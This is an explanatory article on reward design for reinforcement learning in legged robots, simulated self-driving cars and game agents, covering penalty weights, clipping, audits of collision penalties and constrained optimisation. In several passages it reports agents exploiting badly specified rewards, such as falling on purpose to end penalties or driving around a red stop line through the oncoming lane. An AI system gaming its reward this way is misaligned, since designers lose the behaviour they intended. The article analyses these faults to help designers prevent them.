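Introducing penalties gradually does not change the final reward function. If the practised gait earns 1 point a second but loses 1.2 to penalties at full weight, its total is −0.2 points a second, and the reward still favours stopping. The early phase also allows violent movements that the robot later has to unlearn.

A robot can also learn to stand still when the reward for the task comes only at the end. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a robot had to be at a target when the episode ended, and it lost more points per second walking than standing. It learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

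### Falling on purpose

Most simulations end the episode when a robot falls, which also ends its penalties. A robot that loses 0.2 points on every step loses 20 points if it survives for 100 steps. If a fall carries a one-off penalty of 5, a robot that falls immediately loses only 5 points. One that falls at step t loses 0.2t + 5 points, which is less than 20 for any t below 75.

If a walking robot loses 0.2 a step, it loses 200 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Without discounting, the designer therefore needs a penalty above 200 to deter an immediate fall. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future losses add up to at most 20, so a penalty above 20 is enough for an episode of any length.

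Falling is the best policy only if standing still also loses points. Standing still can lose points when the designer writes the task as a penalty, for example by subtracting the difference between the robot's speed and the commanded speed. Until the robot learns to walk, it loses points whatever it does.

A robot that earns points on most steps has a much stronger reason to stay upright. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) gave a running humanoid up to 15 points a step for moving as commanded and subtracted 100 for a crash. At a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 15 points a step is worth about 1,500, all of which the robot loses if it crashes. That loss is far larger than the 100-point penalty, which the robot could earn back in seven good steps.

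Ending episodes early can also discourage inaction. *Robust Fall Recovery for Armless Bipedal-Wheeled Robots Via Force-Guided Learning* (2026) describes robots that have to get up after a fall. If a robot stays in contact with the ground for more than 10 seconds in simulated training, its episode ends and it receives a penalty. Without the penalty, a robot that was losing points on the ground would gain from the early ending.

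### Clipping and alive bonuses

A designer can remove the incentive to fall by replacing every negative total with zero. LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, clips rewards this way by default, according to its *legged robot config* documentation. No step can then lower the robot's score, so ending the episode early never gains points. The clumsy gait that scored −0.5 now scores 0, the same as standing still, so the reward no longer favours standing.

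However, setting negative rewards to zero, known as clipping, hides any improvement that leaves the reward below zero. If the robot earns 0.3 for speed and reduces its penalties from 0.8 to 0.5, its reward stays at 0. Clipping also makes a very bad step count as 0, however large its penalty. Suppose a violent gait earns 1 point on each of nine steps and loses 20 on the tenth, while a gentle gait earns 0.8 on every step. Without clipping, the violent gait totals −11 and the gentle gait 8. With clipping, the violent gait scores higher, by 9 to 8.

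An alive bonus is a fixed reward for every step on which the robot has not failed. Blum and Yoshida gave their rover one to discourage behaviour that ended an episode early, such as turning excessively or rolling over. In the example where each step has a penalty of 0.2, a bonus of 0.3 per step changes the total for 100 steps from −20 to +10.

A bonus for each step the robot stays upright favours caution when some policies fall more often than others, though it would change nothing important if all episodes lasted equally long. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step with a 1% risk of a fall that ends the episode, while standing still earns 0 with no risk. In an episode of up to 1,000 steps, the walking robot lasts about 100 steps on average. With a bonus of b per step, walking returns about 100(1 + b) and standing still returns 1,000b, so standing still is the better policy once b exceeds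 about 0.11.

*Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains policies for up to 50 different robots, combines all these repairs in a reward function of 23 terms:

r = max(0, tracking + c × (bonus₁ − penalties)) + c × bonus₂

The factor c rises from 0 to 1 as the robots improve. The first bonus offsets a small part of the penalties. The second is added outside the clip, so a robot whose penalties exceed its rewards still gains something by staying up. Each bonus adds only 0.05 points a second, or 1 point over a full 20-second episode. Perfect tracking adds 60 points in the same time, so the bonuses alone are too small to make standing still attractive.

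### Testing the weights on a humanoid

Jeon and colleagues tested whether potential-based shaping makes the weights easier to choose, using a simulated MIT Humanoid with its arms fixed. All policies trained on the same basic reward function, with rewards for speed and turning and ordinary penalties for torque, jerky commands and crashes. They then added three hints: keep the trunk upright, keep it 0.6 metres above the ground, and keep the legs straight and symmetrical.

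One group of policies received these hints directly, as a reward on every step for being in a good posture. A second group received them in potential-based form, as a reward for improving the posture and a penalty for worsening it. A third group had no hints. Each group had ten training runs, and the researchers compared the groups by the basic reward alone.

All three groups performed similarly, though the potential-based group learned slightly faster and performed slightly better by the end. Its runs were also more consistent, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.9 for direct hints and 2.0 for no hints. Without hints, the robots tended to run with their legs turned inward and often crashed in fast turns.

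The researchers then tried each hint separately, with weights from 0.1 to 10 times their original values. The potential-based hints worked across most of this range, but high weights on the direct ones led the robot to pursue the posture and neglect its task. The reward for an upright trunk interfered most, since a running body leans and sways. At ten times its normal weight, that reward gives up to 50 points a step, compared with 10 for running at the right speed.

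The 1999 theorem predicts this result, because its guarantee holds at any weight. Strictly speaking, the guarantee did not apply. The researchers found training unstable with the discount factor in the shaping reward, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the agent. The shaping reward then splits into two parts:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01 Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is safe. The rest directly rewards good posture, but is only a hundredth as large. Even at ten times the normal weight, it adds at most 0.1 points a step for an upright trunk, which is too little to outweigh the task reward.

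The study covers one simulated robot and three hints about posture. The torque and crash penalties stayed in their ordinary form, and their weights still needed tuning.

### Weights that change with the danger

*Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) replaces fixed weights with a rule called ROGER. The designer chooses a limit for each penalised quantity, and the rule sets the weights according to how close the robot is to those limits. For each quantity, the rule divides a cautious estimate by the limit and squares the result. The sum of these squares, capped at 1, is Δ. The reward for speed gets a weight of 1 − Δ, and the penalties share Δ in proportion to their squares.

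For example, suppose the limit on both roll and pitch is 0.2 radians, or roughly 10 degrees. If both estimates are 0.1, each squared ratio of estimate to limit is 0.25 and Δ is 0.5. Speed then has a weight of 0.5 and each penalty 0.25. If the estimate for roll alone reaches 0.2, Δ is 1 and speed no longer counts. When the robot stands still and upright, Δ is 0 and only speed counts, so the reward encourages it to start moving.

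The researchers tested ROGER in simulation on the Unitree B1, a 60-kilogram quadruped, with at least ten runs per method and 500 episodes per run. They chose the competing methods' settings by systematic search.

| Method | Final speed | Steps beyond the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | about 0.6 m/s | most (estimated probability 0.85) |
| Well-chosen fixed penalty | about 0.3 m/s | 3 in 25,000 |
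| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 in 50,000 |

The fixed penalty kept the robot within its limits nearly as well as ROGER did, but the robot moved at half the speed. The fixed penalty discourages every small tilt, including harmless ones, while ROGER's penalties carry little weight until the tilt approaches the limit.

A physical B1 then learned to walk from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, without falling. It reached 0.3 metres per second by episode 250, about the same as in simulation at that stage. The robot used a controller that produces rhythmic leg movements, which makes learning gentler than with most neural networks.

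ROGER assumes that the best policy needs little of whatever is penalised, and that small changes to the policy have small effects. Neither assumption holds for a simulated one-legged hopper, which needs torque to hop and falls easily. With ROGER, the hopper still travelled 20% farther and used 57% less torque than with its standard reward function, but ROGER could not guarantee that it stayed upright.

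### When breaking a limit makes penalties cheaper

Chane-Sane and colleagues' *CaT* (2024), short for "Constraints as Terminations", enforces limits during training by scaling down the robot's future rewards after a violation, with larger reductions for larger violations. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues used this method in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, the October 2026 paper on a four-legged robot with an arm. They argue that the method conflicts with ordinary penalties.

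If the task reward is r⁺ and the penalty is λψ, a violation of size δ leaves the robot with

(1 − δ)(r⁺ − λψ) = (1 − δ)r⁺ − (1 − δ)λψ

The violation reduces the penalty as well as the reward. This is a particular problem for power use. Power is torque times joint speed, and the robot has limits on both, so the steps on which it breaks a limit are often the ones with the largest power penalty. For hard limits, such as a fall, δ is 1 and the penalty disappears.

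Suppose a step earns 0.5 for the task and loses 2 for power, for a total of −1.5. A violation with δ at 0.25 raises the total to about −1.1, and a hard violation raises it to 0. Because the method also scales down later rewards, a robot that expects to keep losing points has the same incentive to break a hard limit as to fall on purpose, since either would cancel those losses.

If the step instead earns 2 and loses 0.5, the same violation lowers the total from 1.5 to about 1.1. The scaling factor also shrinks the task reward, so a violation raises the total only when that total is negative.

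The lunar researchers avoid negative totals by making every term non-negative. Their bonus for low power use is w × exp(−power/μ), which is largest when the robot uses no power. They set μ to half the motors' nominal peak power, so the bonus falls to 37% of its maximum at half the peak and 14% at the peak. Unlike clipping, this method rewards every reduction in power.

The new term equals a constant w minus a penalty that can never exceed w. It therefore includes an alive bonus, which a motionless robot receives in full. The penalty is also only slightly larger for very high values than for high ones. *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data* (Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) uses similar exponential terms for a real quadruped, but switches to a penalty that grows linearly once the torque exceeds its limit.

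In simulated tests of the lunar robot, removing all the soft limits, which the robot may break briefly, raised the share of time with excessive knee torque from 0.006% to 13.9%. This supports using the limits, but it doesn't test the non-negative terms against ordinary penalties, so the argument for those terms relies on the algebra.

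## Self-driving research: collision penalties that made crashing acceptable

Researchers who train self-driving cars in simulation usually subtract points for a collision, but many have subtracted so few that a car scores higher by setting off and crashing than by staying parked. Knox, Allievi, Banzhaf and colleagues (2023) found this by auditing published reward functions in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, first released in 2021. They collected 19 papers, including every one they could find on reinforcement learning for driving from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and arbitrarily picked ten for close study. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they wrote to the other papers' authors for the missing details. In one of the ten tasks, collisions appeared to be impossible, which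 left nine reward functions to test.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The first test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never moves. Anyone with a stake in the matter would presumably prefer the parked car, yet seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return. The table lists the rounded, undiscounted returns, with the two functions that passed the test at the bottom.

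| Task and year | Points lost for a collision | Halfway crash | Parked | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, 2017 | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, 2018 | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Racing game, 2018 | 0 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Roundabout, 2019 | 10 | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway, 2019 | 10 | 670 | 0 | 1,360 |
| City driving with a route planner, 2020 | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
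| City driving from camera images, 2020 | 1 | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Crossing an intersection, 2018 | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | 500 or more, rising with speed | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

The paper prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only the second value fits the rest of its calculation.

A car takes many steps per second, so it can quickly offset even the penalties that are large compared with the reward for a single step. The camera-based function gives up to 1 point every tenth of a second, so a tenth of a second of good driving cancels out a collision. The highway function, by Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for speed. If there are 30 steps a second, as assumed in the audit, the car regains the 10 points lost in a collision after a third of a second at top speed.

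In all seven functions that failed, a completed trip still scores at least about twice as much as a halfway crash, so the best policy is to arrive safely where a safe drive is possible. The wrong ranking matters when the car can't manage a safe drive, either because it is still learning or because something blocks the road. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) discusses a car facing an obstacle that never moves. A human driver would wait, but a car that loses points for every step it waits may score higher by hitting the obstacle.

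The roundabout function has this fault. It subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so a car that stays still for ten seconds loses 10 points, the same as the penalty for a collision. A collision also ends the episode and stops further losses, much as a fall does for a walking robot. Even with the discount rate used in training, a car that waits out the whole 50-second episode loses about 29 points.

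### Kilometres per collision

A real car faces some risk of crashing on every trip, so the second test asks how much risk a reward function makes worthwhile. Suppose the car completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway on the rest. Driving and staying parked earn the same on average when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

where G is the return. Solving for p gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash))

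This p is the indifference point. A car that completes a larger share of its trips scores higher by driving, and one that completes a smaller share scores higher by staying parked. For every crash, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips and half of another, so

kilometres per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The ratio p/(1 − p) equals the points the car loses by crashing instead of parking, divided by the points it gains by arriving instead of parking.

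Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing halfway. If it completes one trip in three and crashes on the other two, it earns 100 − 50 − 50 = 0 points, the same as a parked car. Over those three trips it drives 20 km and crashes twice, an average of one crash every 10 km.

If the designer wants driving to have a higher return than not driving only when the car crashes less than once per million kilometres, the threshold is 100,000 trip lengths per crash. The return for a crash must then be about −10 million.

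The two functions that passed the first test did badly on this one. In the crowd-driving task, a crash scores 2,222 points less than parking and an arrival scores about 89 more, so roughly 25 completed trips offset one crash. Each trip is only 40 metres long, so a car that crashes once every 1.02 km scores the same as one that parks. In the intersection task, the break-even distance is 0.11 km per crash.

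Knox and colleagues compared these distances with police-reported collisions in the United States. They took the rate for drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of the extra risk at a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more. A drunk teenager at that rate would crash roughly once every 2,000 km. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than this. Even the strictest, for driving through a crowd, would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the teenager. In the 10 km trip example, the crash return would have to be about −20,000 to require driving as safe as the teenager's.

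The comparison is rough because people don't report every scrape to the police, and the audit had to assume trip lengths and speeds where the papers gave none. The racing game was also never meant to meet road-safety standards. But the difference is a factor of 2,000, so the estimates could be far off and a large gap would remain.

### The case for small penalties

Designers have a reason to keep collision penalties small. A car that has just begun to learn crashes often. If the penalty is large, the car correctly learns that parking gives a higher return than driving at its current skill, so it stays still, as some walking robots do. In the example above, a beginner that crashes on one trip in five does better by driving than by parking only if the crash return is above −400. A car that crashes on one trip in 1,000 still does better by driving at a crash return of −99,000. At −10 million,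 driving is better only if fewer than about one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash.

Knox and colleagues answer that this is also an argument against a permanently small penalty. A penalty small enough to keep a beginner moving is too weak for a better driver, so it would have to grow as the car improves. But the true reward defines the task, so it shouldn't depend on how well the car currently drives. They propose that designers write the true reward with the risk tolerance they want on real roads and treat any leniency as temporary shaping. The penalty's weight rises gradually during training, as it does for some walking robots, and once it reaches its true value, the best policies are the ones that are best under the true reward. Designers can also start with a policy that already drives reasonably well.

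If the car still crashes too often when the collision penalty's weight reaches its true value, it will learn to stay parked. Staying parked is correct by the designer's own standard, but it is little help to a researcher who needs the car to drive.

The audit did not test this proposal. It lists as future work a demonstration that cars can learn from a reward function that passes its checks. Large penalties also make expected returns hard for a neural network to learn, because the returns change drastically near a collision. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) describes this problem in later work on the crowd-driving system. The collision penalty there is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, so it rises from 500 points at a standstill to 36,500 at the top speed of 6 metres per second. Cai and Hsu kept the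 penalty and split the estimate of expected returns into two smoother parts, one for collisions and one for everything else. The network learns the parts separately, and the system adds them together.

To find the true weight, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $10, one death weighs as much as 1.16 million trips.

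### How the designers arrived at their numbers

The two tests are among eight sanity checks. The others check for reward shaping without a safety guarantee, loopholes that trained policies exploit, outcomes that the reward function omits or counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions of the task.

Of the 19 papers, 13 clearly used shaping rewards. The auditors studied ten papers closely, including eight of these 13, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. For example, one function subtracts points for changing lanes, which also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. The auditors judged that all ten functions left out at least one outcome that matters, such as the passengers' experience.

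All eight teams that described their process had used trial and error, which may explain why so many penalties were small. A designer who raises the collision penalty and sees the car stop will lower it again until the car moves, so the resulting penalty suits a car that drives poorly in a short training run. One benefit of trial and error is that designers probably notice and remove spectacular loopholes, and the audit found none.

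Knox and colleagues accept trial and error in two situations. Designers may tune a shaping reward if they keep it separate from the true reward, and they may change the true reward if a trained policy makes them realise they wanted something else.

Booth and colleagues tested how trial and error affects the design of reward functions. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function for this task is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

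The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (the size of each correction during training) and ranked them again. The new rankings barely correlated with the old ones, at 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One reward function led to a total true score of about 94,000 over training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99. When the researchers compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions, the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25. A designer who tunes a reward function with one algorithm therefore learns little about how it will work with another.

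In a second experiment, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, had an hour to produce the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and tried an average of 4.1 different reward functions. The final reward functions had a correct best policy in 83% of cases when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

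Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and settled on one that worked in the easiest layout. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried and discarded a function that did much better than their final one with at least one standard algorithm.

One participant assigned −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each number seems reasonable. At the water the agent collects 0.3 on most steps, but if it leaves for the food it risks getting thirsty and losing a point on every step back. Most participants (83%) chose their numbers this way, by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The small collision penalties in the driving papers suggest the same mistake.

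The grid world is far simpler than driving, and an hour is a short time. But the participants only had to choose four numbers, and 97% of them added shaping even though the algorithms could have learned from the true measure without it.

Designers still have few tools for catching such errors. In 2024, Abouelazm and colleagues found no automatic method for validating a driving reward, only the manual checks from the audit. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposed a metric of how closely a reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's.

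### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Newer designs often penalise danger before a collision happens. *REAP* (2026), a system for automatic parking, replaces the usual fixed collision penalty with one for predicted collisions and adds another for driving too close to obstacles. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) surrounds each vehicle with a zone in which the penalty grows as the gap shrinks. The size of the zone depends partly on the room both vehicles would need to stop in the worst case.

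They trained cars to cross simulated intersections without traffic lights and tested them on three that the cars had not seen before. Adding the risk penalty to an otherwise identical reward function had these effects:

| Traffic | Collisions without risk penalty | Collisions with it | Off-road exits without it | Off-road exits with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
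| Medium | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| Dense | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Collisions fell by 21 percentage points on average, but cars left the road more often, which offset part of that gain. Even the improved cars crashed far too often for real use.

The reward for ending a trip would also fail the audit's second test. An arrival earns up to 50 points, and a collision subtracts between 25 and 50, depending on speed. The researchers tuned this scale by experiment. If only these final rewards count, a car that crashes once every 1 to 1.5 trips scores the same as one that stays parked. The researchers dropped the penalty for running out of time so that a car can wait for others to pass, but the speed term still subtracts 0.125 points for every stationary step. A car that waits 200 steps therefore loses as many points as it would in the mildest collision.

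The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) has similar proportions. It gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On these numbers alone, the car would break even at about one crash per trip. However, safe reinforcement learning often adds a separate limit on danger, so the reward may not be the only restraint on the car.

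Some designers limit the penalty for reasons unrelated to safety. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) clips each step's reward to between −20 and 50 to keep training stable. A crash therefore can't subtract more than 20 points, whatever weight the designer gives it.

*Beyond Policy Support* (October 2026) partly avoids the problem. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches, and any stretch with a collision gets −5 in total, however much progress the car made in it. Speeding into an obstacle therefore scores worse than stopping in front of it. Rewards from earlier stretches still count, though, so a long drive that ends in a crash can score higher than staying parked.

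In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) deliberately varied the collision penalty. In self-play, many copies of one policy drive among each other. Each copy received a collision weight drawn at random between 0 and 1, so that the traffic included both careful and reckless drivers. The researchers then tested the policy at the highest weight, where a collision at 10 metres per second subtracts 2 points, as much as a car gains by reaching eight waypoints. Reaching eight waypoints takes about 40 seconds, or 400 metres at that speed, so a car that crashes roughly once every 400 metres scores the same as a parked car, ignoring the much smaller rewards for each step.

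Some cars driven by their policy also ran red lights without being penalised. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so these cars went around it through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. As with the flower bed's hidden corner, a larger penalty would not have helped.

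The self-play results also show the limits of the audit's tests. Sisask and colleagues took their reward terms from Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or off-road incidents. A policy can therefore be very safe even though its reward function would make far more dangerous driving worthwhile. Gigaflow's cars could complete their trips without crashing and earned more by doing so. The indifference point predicts behaviour only when the car doesn't have that option.

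*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving policies on two rewards. The simple one had terms for reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, and the more complex one also covered comfort and lane position. With both rewards, the policies rarely caused collisions among their own copies but did much worse among cars that followed a different driving model. The paper credits Gigaflow's randomly varied reward weights with making its policies more robust, but notes that designers then have to tune the range of the weights instead of the weights themselves.

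## A game character told to avoid lava: fixed penalties against explicit limits

Designers can state how often an unwanted event may happen and let the training program find the penalty weight, instead of choosing it themselves. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried both approaches on a navigation task for computer-controlled characters in video games. The character earns 1 point for reaching a green tile in an arena, and a small shaping reward guides it there. It should also look at a marker on at least 90% of steps, stay out of lava on at least 99%, and have energy left on at least 99%.

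With fixed penalties, the reward for each step is

R′ = R − w₁ × (not looking) − w₂ × (in lava) − w₃ × (out of energy)

where each bracket is 1 if the event occurs on that step and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers tried seven values for each weight, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps on every combination.

| Penalties in the reward | Training runs | Agents that obeyed the rules and did the task well |
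|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | many, with weights between 0.1 and 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker rule is easy to combine with the task, because the character can walk in one direction while looking in another. The agents obeyed it at all seven penalty weights. Avoiding lava interferes much more with reaching the tile. Most of the 49 agents trained with both penalties either broke a rule or did badly at the task. One of the two good agents had weights of 0.1 and 2, and the other had 0.25 and 1.

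Each extra penalty multiplies the number of runs by seven, so the same search with five penalties would take 16,807 runs and about 50 billion steps. An experienced designer or one with a better search method would need fewer runs. The grid was coarse, with neighbouring values roughly a factor of two apart, so the researchers may have missed good combinations of three weights between the ones they tried.

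### Stating a limit instead of a weight

The alternative is to keep the cost of unwanted events separate from the reward. The designer asks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected cost and d the limit. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of training environments for such problems, gives the example of a car penalised for each collision. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of fixing the penalty before training, and the training program raises the penalty until the car meets that rate.

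The usual method combines the reward and the cost in one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The number λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that changes during training. The program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy on the reward R − λC, as if λ were an ordinary penalty weight. Then it measures how often the agent has broken the rule and updates the multiplier:

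λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. Suppose the agent is allowed to spend 1% of its steps in lava, it actually spends 5%, and η is 10. Each update then adds 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 to λ. Once the agent avoids lava completely, each update subtracts 0.1. If there are several rules, each has its own multiplier.

If η is zero, λ never changes and the method is the same as a fixed penalty. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, use this comparison to argue that deep learning should handle strict requirements with constraints. A badly chosen η makes training slow or unstable but doesn't change the problem the designer set, as a badly chosen fixed weight does.

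Roy and colleagues made the limits easy to choose by using only costs that are 0 or 1 on each step, so the average cost is the share of steps on which the event occurs. A designer knows what "at most 10% of steps" means before training, but the effect of a weight of 0.25 depends on the other rewards, the map and the learning algorithm. With other kinds of cost, the limit can be as hard to choose as a weight. In experiments from 2020, Zhang and colleagues first had to train agents without constraints to find the typical range of costs.

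Ray, Achiam and Amodei make the same point about safety requirements in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym. A designer can't convert a requirement into the right penalty weight, or check whether a given weight meets the requirement, without training the agent.

Ramirez and colleagues measured the difference on a task outside reinforcement learning. A program had to sort examples into two classes while giving one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them brought the average to within one percentage point of the target. The five smallest changed the multiplier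 too slowly to reach it in time. At the target, the program classified 84% of examples correctly, compared with 74% for the closest fixed weight.

The researchers acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and about 2 might well have found one that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run. In another of their examples, a designer who wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters needed seven runs to find a suitable weight by repeatedly halving the search interval. Adjusting a multiplier during training made each run at most about 5% slower.

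Ramirez and colleagues also argue that an explicit limit makes it easier to hold designers to account. If a team raises the lava limit from 1% to 3%, anyone can see that it has relaxed the rule. Lowering a penalty weight may put the agent in lava just as often, but it looks like routine tuning.

### When no fixed weight gives the right answer

For some problems, searching for a better weight cannot help. Suppose an agent has three possible policies and the limit on expected cost is 4. Policy A earns 10 points at a cost of 10, B earns 0 points at a cost of 0, and C earns 3 points at a cost of 4. With a fixed weight w, a policy's score is its reward minus w times its cost.

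| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Any weight below 1 selects A, which breaks the limit, and any weight above 1 selects B, which does nothing. No weight selects C, because C beats B only when the weight is below 0.75 and beats A only when it is above about 1.17.

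An agent can do better than C by following A in 40% of episodes and B in the rest. Its average cost is then exactly 4, and it earns 4 points on average, one more than C. The best policy for a constrained problem often has to involve chance in this way. At a weight of 1, every mixture of A and B scores 0, including A all the time, so even a designer who found that exact weight couldn't be sure that training would produce the 40% mixture.

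Adjusting the multiplier λ during training makes the agent alternate between A and B in the right proportion. While λ is below 1, the agent follows A, which exceeds the limit by 6, so with η at 0.01 each update adds 0.06 to λ. Once λ passes 1, the agent switches to B, which is 4 below the limit, and each update subtracts 0.04. These changes balance when the agent follows A 40% of the time. Averaged over training, the agent meets the limit and earns 4 points. But if the designer stops training and keeps the latest policy, that policy is either A or B rather than a mix of the two.

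In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues proved that this happens more generally and illustrated it with a patrol task. An agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can return to the base or stay. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. If it tosses a coin to choose between its two available moves, it spends a third of its time in each place, which solves the task perfectly.

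Fixed rewards cannot reliably produce this behaviour. Suppose each step at the base earns 1 point.

- If a step at either site also earns 1 point, every policy earns the same, and the agent may as well stay at one site for ever.
- If both sites earn less than the base, the agent goes back to the base on every second step. That leaves half its time for the two sites, which need two-thirds.
- If both sites earn more than the base, the agent has no reason to leave the first site it reaches.
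- If one site earns more than the other, the agent neglects the other.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by continuing to adjust the multipliers after training. They train a policy to take the current multipliers as an input along with the state. When the agent is running, the multiplier for a neglected site rises until the agent goes there. They proved that the agent then meets its limits in the long run and earns close to the maximum possible reward, and that the gap shrinks as the step size gets smaller.

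Damping, which limits how sharply the multiplier changes, can also help. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues with a single adjustable number, every fixed weight leads to one of two extremes, and the right answer lies between them. Ordinary multiplier updates don't settle on that answer, but damped updates reached it at every limit the researchers tested.

### When a large penalty is enough

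If the limit in the three-policy example is 0 instead of 4, B is the only acceptable policy, and any weight above 1 selects it, even a million. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for failures that an agent should never have, such as a crash. Some finite penalty is large enough that, from every state where the agent can still avoid failure for ever, every best policy does so and earns as much as any failure-free policy can. All larger penalties work too. The theorem doesn't cover states where a crash is already unavoidable, such as when a fast car is a metre from a wall.

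The required size follows from comparing a fatal mistake with the worst safe position. Suppose that after a fatal mistake the agent fails within T steps. Discounting reduces a penalty p to no less than pγ^T, and before the failure the agent can collect at most R points per step. If V_min is the lowest return that a safe policy gets from any safe state, the penalty has to satisfy roughly

p > [R(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) − V_min] / γ^T

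The exact threshold also includes a term for the rewards on the step where the agent makes the mistake. With γ at 0.9, R at 1 and V_min at 0, the penalty must exceed about 8 if failure follows within 5 steps, 73 if it follows within 20 and 1,900 if it follows within 50.

Massiani and colleagues therefore recommend penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf and breaks if it hits the floor. If the designer applies the penalty when the robot drives over the edge, T is 0, and any penalty over 1 is enough in the calculation above.

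Shaping rewards can also increase the penalty needed to prevent failure. In a satellite simulation, failure meant falling too low or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was for reaching a stable position at the right distance, any penalty above zero kept the satellite safe. When the reward was instead 1 for being near the right distance at any speed, a satellite on its way to failure could collect it while passing, and the penalty had to reach 111. A third reward, which subtracted points for fast movement and thruster use, required a penalty of 136 because some safe states now had lower returns than some states from which failure was unavoidable.

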